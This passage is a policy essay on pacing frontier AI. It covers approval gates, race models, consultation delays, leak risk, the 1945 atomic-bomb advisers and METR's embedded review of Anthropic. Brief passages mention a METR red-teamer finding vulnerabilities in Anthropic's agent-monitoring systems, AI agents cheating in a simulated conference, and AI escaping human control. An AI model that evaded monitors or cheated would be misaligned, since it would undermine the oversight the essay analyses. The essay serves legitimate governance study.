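The nearest thing to a national scheme in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed it in September, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December:

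- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

All of this is voluntary. The auditors have no deadline, and none of the listed commitments requires a company to get an auditor's approval before training or releasing a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even a binding Accord would amount to staged approval only if an auditor could block a model's training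 or release.

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. It kept the framework confidential, and in September policy advocates asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Their request is reasonable because outsiders can't judge a review without knowing what a model has to do to pass, though the tests may have to stay secret.

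*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers the government four options. The simplest is to halt improvements to frontier models for a while. Another is to make companies spend most of their computing power on serving customers and on safety research that they publish. The government could also bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The most ambitious option is the closest to staged approval. Several outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company was creating, and the government would set a monthly limit on that risk, perhaps a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe.

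Small approvals can add up. Under a 1% monthly risk limit, three companies that each ran the full 1% risk for 18 months would together create about a 42% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project admits that this limit is enormously high, and defends it only as better than the 75% chance it assumes for development at full speed. Anyone who approves a series of steps should therefore keep a running total of the risk, because each step can look harmless compared with the one before.

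By November, members of the group preferred rules that need less judgment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies record what they use their chips for, have an auditor verify the figures, and limit the share used to make AI more capable. An auditor can count hours of chip use without deciding whether a model is safe. But such a limit would slow safe research as well as dangerous research.

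### Who controls the gates

Critics suspect that AI companies will design gates that suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote after Amodei's September essay that its proposals all benefited Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf also doubts that independent reviewers with desks inside a company would stay independent, because people invested in the company would be funding their salaries if they earned as much as its engineers, and reviewers who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse. Supervisors who work inside banks do better because the law puts them there.

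Amodei's November plan answers part of this because it would legally require outside reviewers and testing. He also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they followed every rule (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Both would limit the damage if companies captured the federal regulator.

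But the plan would allow licensed private organisations to do the testing, and a company that can pick its own tester has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Banks did this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. The regulator should assign the tester, and the company should pay for the testing through a common fund.

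A company can also remove an approval gate it set for itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful companies stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. The argument has some merit, because one company's pause may not make the world much safer. But the promise could only matter when keeping it put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, but no outsider can hold the company to that either.

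Companies will sometimes have good reasons to change a gate, since the early rules are bound to contain mistakes. NIH, for example, was right to loosen its rules on recombinant DNA. A company could make its promises more credible by agreeing to weaken a gate only with the consent of the outsiders who enforce it, and only for models it hasn't started to train. Then it couldn't relax a rule just because a finished model had failed.

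Gates can also come too late. Westover compares a company that plans to stop only when it reaches a dangerous model to a driver who brakes only at the edge of a cliff. Thieves may copy a company's methods or weights long before the model reaches a release gate. Westover would slow everyone down now, for instance by barring models less than six months old from AI research, while researchers work out how to assess the risks. Gates before training and internal use partly answer this objection, but they do nothing about methods already stolen.

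### Steps that cannot be divided

Some irreversible actions can't be approved in stages. A team can't destroy a tenth of the world's GPUs, see how governments react, and then ask permission to destroy the rest. A company also can't test the effects of publishing a model's weights by first releasing them to a small part of the internet.

The team could still stage the preparations for a pivotal act, with separate approvals to build the necessary AI, test it in simulations and make it ready for use. The danger is that momentum will keep the project going after the original reason for it has disappeared. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. When Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt, he left, but hardly anyone else treated the news as a reason to stop. Before each approval, the outsiders should ask whether the original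 reason for the plan still holds, as well as whether the latest test succeeded.

Several groups can review the plan for the final step at the same time. If their mistakes are independent and any one of them can stop the step, three groups that each catch 60% of fatal flaws will together miss 6.4%, whether they work one after another for a year or side by side for a week. But the team never gets the evidence that a smaller step would have produced, so the reviewers should demand a much stronger safety case than they would if another approval stage followed.

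## What delay costs and what it buys

Outside input can take from a day or two for a few phone calls to about a year for a citizens' assembly. While a team waits, it may lose customers or its lead over a rival, and people who would benefit from the technology go without it. In return, the team may learn something that changes its decision.

### Option value

When a step is irreversible and the team expects to learn more, waiting has a value that economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of land that a planner could develop or leave wild. The planner can put off building and still build later, but can't undo the development after finding out how much people would have valued the wild land. A planner who ignores the chance to learn more will therefore underestimate the case for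 leaving the land alone, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, express option value as a difference:

option value = value of later information if the team waits − value of later information if it acts now

If the step is irreversible, information that arrives after the team has acted cannot change the decision.

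Waiting has no option value if the team won't learn anything that could change its decision. Amodei thinks this was the problem with the 2023 calls to pause AI, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Anyone who asks for a delay should be able to say what they expect to learn from it.

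Waiting can also do permanent damage, and then option value favours acting early. Fisher and Hanemann's example is a polluted lake. If the authorities build a treatment plant soon enough, the trout eventually recover, and the plant can still be switched off later. If they wait too long, another species takes the trout's place, and the trout may never return even when the water is clean again. An AI company would be in the same position if its unreleased model could find a flaw in hospital software that attackers were about to discover. A long review of whether to share the model with the software's makers might not finish until after the attack.

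Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives with time, or from separate research, regardless of what the decision maker does. That is only partly true of AI, because some faults appear only when people use a model. A company that has learned all it can from testing may gain more from a limited release that it can withdraw than from another month of waiting.

### A worked example

Suppose a step has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 300. The units could be lives or billions of dollars. Acting now is worth

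0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

A consultation would catch 70% of the bad cases but wrongly stop 10% of the good ones. Consulting first, and acting only if the reviewers agree, is worth

0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 300 = 54

The consultation adds 34. If each month of delay costs 10, it pays only if it takes less than 3.4 months.

The answer depends heavily on how bad the bad case is. The table varies only that number. Where acting now would do more harm than good on average, the table compares consulting with dropping the step, which is worth 0.

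| Loss in the bad case | Value of acting now | Value of consulting first, before the cost of delay | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 66 | 0.6 months |
| 300 | 20 | 54 | 3.4 months |
| 400 | 0 | 48 | 4.8 months |
| 600 | −40 | 36 | 3.6 months |
| 1,200 | −160 | 0 | None |

A worse danger doesn't always justify a longer consultation. The longest worthwhile delay here comes at a loss of 400, where the team has no idea whether to act. At a loss of 1,200, even a step that has passed the review isn't worth taking, because the few disasters the reviewers miss cancel out all the successes. The team then needs a much better review, or it should give up the step. Losing control of AI systems surely belongs near the bottom of the table or below it.

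The benefit of delay also depends on the quality of the advice. With the original loss of 300, reviewers who caught only 30% of the bad cases would add 10 instead of 34, enough to offset one month of delay. Advisers who share the team's blind spots may catch no more than that.

The example also assumes that every month of delay causes the same loss. In a race, waiting might cause almost no loss for three months and a large one on the day a rival catches up.

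### Racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a race affects caution. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

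Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

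s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

Safety can't go above 1. Below that limit, doubling either the number of teams or their hostility halves safety. A larger μ raises safety, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, so that skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

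| Teams and hostility | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility raise the risk, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, knowing how the teams compare raises it too, because a team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

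In some cases, though, making every team's capability public lowers the risk. With two teams, μ at 1 and hostility at 0.5, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk slightly when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

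These percentages aren't forecasts. The teams in the model can't negotiate or learn anything new about the danger, which is the main thing outsiders could tell them about. The model therefore doesn't justify hiding safety problems from rivals, but it does suggest that reviewers who visit several companies should be careful about telling one how far along another is.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, the leader is completely safe if e is 0.5, but only half as safe if e is 1. A lead therefore gives the leader time for caution, but less of it when the competitors fear each other.

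### How much time does a real lead buy?

Real leads are hard to measure. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated how much earlier American companies had reached the same level. The estimate was only five to seven weeks on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which accounts for each test's difficulty.

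Those figures describe the past, but a team deciding whether to wait needs to know how long a rival will take to reach the team's present level. scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos 6.6 to 12.5 months after Anthropic announced it in April. So in the same week, somebody could truthfully have described the Chinese companies as five weeks or a year behind.

Changing the tests can immediately change how models rank. In late October Artificial Analysis added harder tests of software engineering and scientific work. A Chinese technology commentary, 祁 (2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth in the world to twelfth after the change. It scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

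Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models with published weights trailed the best closed models by four months in the first part of this year.

A lead of four to seven months is long enough for an expert elicitation, a citizens' jury or Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, though not for a full citizens' assembly. But that is one country's lead over another. A single American company probably leads its nearest rival by only a matter of weeks, and would lose that lead if it held a long consultation alone. OpenAI's and Google's best models both score 62 on the new index, just behind Fable 5.2, and in the summer OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol about a month after Fable 5. If the American companies all waited together, they could use the longer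 lead.

A pause might also shrink the lead by less than the length of the pause. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If half of a follower's progress came from copying and it ran out of new things to copy, a ten-week pause would shrink the lead by only about five weeks.

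Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States might lose almost no speed overall by slowing down. Parrack estimates that it actually has about nine times China's computing power for AI. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can make up lost time by running more AI researchers and experiments at once. This argument is weaker if China pools its chips and the American companies don't, or if export controls fail. It also compares countries, so it gives a company little reason to worry less about a rival in the same city.

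Some delays don't reduce a company's lead. A company that postpones a release but keeps using the model for its own research loses sales, but its research continues. If it also stops using the model internally, its research slows too. Companies already hold models back for other reasons. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced the model and 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5. A citizens' jury takes about ten weeks including preparation, so one could have reported before the public release without delaying it, though too late to inform the decision to use Mythos internally.

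### The case for hurrying

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Multiplied by millions of families, that is the main argument against delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it gives people more expected years than never building it when

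(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

The result compares launching now with never launching, which makes it less reckless than it looks. When Bostrom lets people launch later, after more safety work, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to develop the AI quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Researchers learn fastest just after the system exists, because they can then study it directly. That pause would leave time for most kinds of outside input.

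Bostrom's figures can also be used to estimate how much a consultation must reduce risk to justify the delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 12 million people, or 0.15% of humanity, die during a ten-week delay. If we generously assume that superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths from its first day, the consultation saves more lives than the delay loses if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.15 percentage points. For a year-long assembly, the threshold is about 0.8 points. Either reduction is plausible for a good review but not for a ceremonial one. Bostrom counts only people alive today, and anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk. Häggström finds the paper's support for rushing ahead abhorrent in present circumstances.

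The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. The eight billion people affected wouldn't all choose the same launch date, which is a reason to ask them. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to accept another when they need it. Work may move to less careful developers, or from civilian companies to the military. Chips and methods may keep improving during the pause, so that progress jumps when it ends. A short consultation by one company carries much less of this risk than a worldwide halt.

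Rivals are the other reason to hurry. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". If the developer who takes the lead is less careful, a responsible team's delay could make the world less safe.

It is sometimes true that delay would let a rival get ahead, but it is also convenient for a company to believe. Every company in a race can say this about the others, so if it excused one from scrutiny, it would excuse them all. Anthropic relied on a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. A company that wants to skip a review because of a rival should name the rival, say what it expects the rival to do and by when, and show the evidence to someone outside. It should also explain how the review would slow it down, since reviewers can often work while the company's own tests are still running.

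The company and its reviewers should agree beforehand on how to measure the lead. Otherwise the company can pick whichever measure makes its rival look closest. They should also check from time to time that the race is still under way.

### Shortening the wait

Some events move so fast that a review started afterwards comes too late. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a simulated mathematics conference that Google DeepMind researchers ran with AI agents, in which people read the agents' complaints about cheating only after the conference had ended. A company that lets AI systems work on their successors could likewise receive an accurate warning that nobody reads in time. It can avoid this only by doing most of its consulting early.

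Consulting on a rule before any case arises causes the least delay. For example, a citizens' jury could set conditions for publishing a model's weights. Applying a finished rule might take only a day. People also judge more calmly when no launch date is near. But nobody can foresee every case, and a rule could easily have the same kind of gap as the forecasting question that didn't cover the suspension of Fable 5. A rule should therefore specify who decides when a case doesn't fit it, and require the company to wait for their decision.

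A standing body saves the weeks it takes to recruit people and explain the technology to them. Anthropic promised in September to give embedded evaluators continuing access close to an employee's. They are to check its training methods as well as its finished models, and to report incidents. Such people already know the system when a decision comes up. But they may also have come to see it as the staff do, and their power to report doesn't let them stop anything. Adding one or two reviewers who have never worked with the company would take a little longer, but the group would be less likely to share the same mistakes.

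A company can also agree on triggers, which are test results that require it to stop or allow it to continue. In Bostrom's model with safety tests, the developer fixes a policy of launching earlier if the tests keep going well and later if they don't, rather than fixing a launch date. The model assumes that a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so the tests reliably catch only very dangerous systems. If nobody improved the system between tests, one with an 80% risk would pass three in a row less than 1% of the time, but one with a 20% risk would pass all three about half the time. As with approval gates, the company shouldn't be able to change its triggers without an outsider's consent.

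A deadline stops a review from dragging on, but the parties have to decide what happens if the reviewers miss it. Suppose that, in the worked example without the monthly cost of delay, the reviewers finish on time in half of all cases. The arrangement is then worth 37 on average if unfinished cases go ahead by default, and 27 if the company drops them. If the loss in the bad case is 600 instead of 300, those values become −2 and 18. Default approval is therefore better than default refusal when the step would be worth taking without any review, and worse otherwise.

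The case for treating a missed deadline as a refusal is stronger in practice than this suggests, because reviewers will probably be slowest with the cases that worry them most. Default approval also rewards a company for handing over its evidence late, so the review period should start only when the reviewers have everything they asked for. Default refusal, however, lets reviewers block a good project by doing nothing. They should have to explain a missed deadline in public, and a second panel should then decide within a week or two.

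In an emergency, a team may have to act first and let others review the decision later. This works well for reversible actions. A company that suspends a model on Friday can restore it on Monday if the reviewers disagree, having lost a weekend's revenue. Later review doesn't work for publishing weights or disabling a rival's computers, because the reviewers couldn't undo the damage. Emergency powers should therefore mostly be powers to stop things. They should also expire after a few days unless someone outside the team renews them, so that the team can't keep using them after the emergency ends.

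## Secrecy and leaks

Every outsider a team consults is one more person who could reveal its plans. Some AI secrets are dangerous to spread, so a team may have a good reason to consult fewer people. But a team that only wants to avoid criticism will give the same reason, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

### What can leak

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described many kinds in *Information Hazards* (2011). The danger can lie in detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or just in a general idea, such as using a fission chain reaction to make a bomb. Drawing attention to a fact that is already public can also do harm, because attackers may not have noticed it among all the other things they could try.

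A team that consults outsiders about an AI model might leak a dangerous method, such as working steps for breaking into hospital software. This is the most harmful kind of leak, but it is often the easiest to prevent, because most reviewers can judge whether to release a model without learning the exact steps it would give an attacker.

The team might also leak a commercial secret, such as a cheaper way to train models. The leak would cost the company money and speed up its rivals, which may make everyone less careful. Because of this safety risk, a company can describe almost any trade secret as a safety matter, sometimes correctly.

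The fact that something is possible can leak even if nobody reveals how to do it. Researchers who know that a problem has a solution will keep working on it for longer and can more easily get funding. A team can hardly ask for advice about a new ability without revealing that it exists, and staying silent can also give it away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

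### How the risk grows with numbers

If each of n people leaks a secret with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This is the formula for the unilateralist's curse with a different mistake in it.

| People told | If each leaks with probability 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

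If a team cuts the chance that each reviewer leaks from 1% to 0.1%, it can consult about ten times as many people for the same total risk. It might do this by letting reviewers read the evidence only on the company's own computers.

The added risk of a leak also depends on how many people already know. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, telling ten outsiders raises the risk from 5% to 14% when five people already know it, but only from 63% to 67% when a hundred employees do. A company that has told its whole research department can't plausibly cite leaks as a reason not to tell three reviewers.

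The worked example about delay gives a rough idea of how much leak risk is worth accepting. Consulting added 34 to the value of a step whose bad case was a loss of 300. If a leak would also mean a loss of 300, consulting ten reviewers would create an expected loss of about 29, so it would still be slightly worthwhile before counting any delay. Consulting a hundred people would create an expected loss of 190, which no plausible improvement in the advice could justify.

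The formula wrongly assumes that people leak independently. If ten reviewers keep their notes on one server that has a 5% chance of being hacked, however discreet they are, the total risk rises from 10% to 14%. Reviewers are attractive targets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models from METR, which tests frontier models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses.

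People also differ in how likely they are to leak. If nine of ten people would never leak and the tenth has a 50% chance of doing so, the average chance is 5%, but the group's risk is 50% instead of the 40% in the table. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, was a physicist at Los Alamos with full clearance, so consulting fewer outsiders would not have stopped him.

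### The consultations of 1945

The decision to use the atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a government seeking advice on an irreversible step in near-total secrecy. Harry Truman, then vice president, knew almost nothing about the bomb until he became president in April 1945. In May the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise Truman. Its eight members were Stimson and an assistant, three other officials, and three scientists who managed wartime research. Four physicists from the project served on a scientific panel: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. All the advisers were already insiders, as they were for the calculation about setting fire to the atmosphere.

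The committee's main task was to plan for atomic energy after the war. On 31 May some of those present discussed over lunch whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. They worried that the bomb might fail, or that Japan might move Allied prisoners to the site. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

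Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of their work and had more time to think about its consequences. Seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, completed a report on 11 June. They argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, and that a surprise attack would make it much harder to win other countries' trust for international control of the bomb. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

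Franck took the report to Washington, was told that Stimson was away, and left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. There is no clear evidence that Stimson read the report. But his staff asked the scientific panel about a demonstration, and on 16 June the panel replied that it could propose none "likely to bring an end to the war".

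The panel added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Oppenheimer later testified, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." The physicists could compare a demonstration with an attack, but not with a diplomatic offer, because they hadn't seen the Japanese messages that American codebreakers were reading.

While the people discussing the bomb knew little about surrender terms, the diplomats had to discuss those terms without mentioning the bomb. On 29 May the acting secretary of state, Joseph Grew, met Stimson and others to propose telling Japan that it could keep its emperor. Stimson wrote in his diary that the meeting was awkward because some of the people there were not allowed to know about the bomb.

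Some dissent did arrive. Ralph Bard, the Navy's representative on the committee, changed his mind and wrote to Stimson's office on 27 June to recommend giving Japan two or three days' warning. As a member, he knew where to send his memorandum. Leo Szilárd had no such route for the petition he and 69 colleagues signed on 17 July, which asked that Japan be offered terms first. It went through Compton and the Army to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and strongly favoured using the bomb. Groves held it until 1 August, when Truman was still in Europe for the Potsdam conference and the first bomb was five days away.

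The Army could have had a better picture of what scientists thought. In July Compton arranged a poll of 150 of them in Chicago. Only 15% favored using the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. The most popular answer, with 46%, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. The phrase could mean destroying a small target or a city, so both sides could claim the result as support.

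A secret 1943 agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, but Britain's consent on 4 July 1945 was little more than a formality. The physicist Niels Bohr, an adviser who questioned the secrecy itself, urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb. They rejected the idea and agreed to have him investigated as a possible leak.

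Wider consultation might not have changed the decision to use the atomic bomb, since Truman badly wanted to end the war and most of his senior advisers agreed with him. But partly because of secrecy, nobody compared all the options with all the facts in hand. The secrecy also protected less than its defenders believed, because Fuchs and other spies kept Stalin better informed about the bomb than nearly all of Congress was.

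### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are an attempt to improve on the 1945 panel. They see a company's secrets, as the panel saw the Army's, but they also publish their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

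METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work several times. It read both the unredacted and redacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, which relied on a staff survey METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much.

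The most ambitious review ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

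Most of the METR team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

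METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. In informal polls, employees reported a much larger effect. They said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

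The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research, and its August risk report considered whether AI had doubled the pace of its work. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that the speed-up was significant but less than twofold. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

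In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold. This is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators are useful. But METR published its finding on 5 November, nearly four months later, and could not make Anthropic act on it.

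Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

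Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other AI developers go faster. That reason is coherent, since an account of exactly what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to do so. But Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The public also needs the missing details to judge how close Anthropic is to recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

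The terms may now restrict Anthropic more. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the October arrangement doesn't let Anthropic block publication, and Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. In the assessment that began in August, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

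### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. The essay appeared in September, before METR's largest assessment. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic can also take away any access or power METR has there.

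Some later details support this criticism. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. For an earlier evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had let Anthropic review and edit the summary before signing off on the final text.

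METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. In 2026 it also published two conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, one about the weak February report and one about the threshold. So the criticism that METR lacks authority is much stronger than the criticism that it tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. Two and a half people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size.

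Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. A financial auditor can keep a client's books private because accountants already agree on how to read them. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and they can only develop one by criticising each other's evidence. Redacting that evidence therefore weakens the review and also slows the science, which more independent reviewers wouldn't fix.

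### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies say they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

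So the companies kept the dangerous method secret and disclosed only that AI had found flaws in some algorithms in current use. They had little choice about disclosing this much, since banks and hospitals won't hurry to replace their cryptography without a reason. But the disclosure also helps attackers, who now know that AI can find such flaws. Each reassurance about what is safe narrows their search further. They can ignore the newer standards, and the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, which is widely used in online finance. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although its owners couldn't know whether the findings affected it.

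Withholding the method was the right first step, because the companies can publish it later but could never take it back. But secrecy leaves outsiders dependent on a few people who have seen the evidence. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). That second opinion is useful, but both governments also break codes, so they may gain from an attack that stays secret, and most people who rely on these algorithms live in other countries.

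The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

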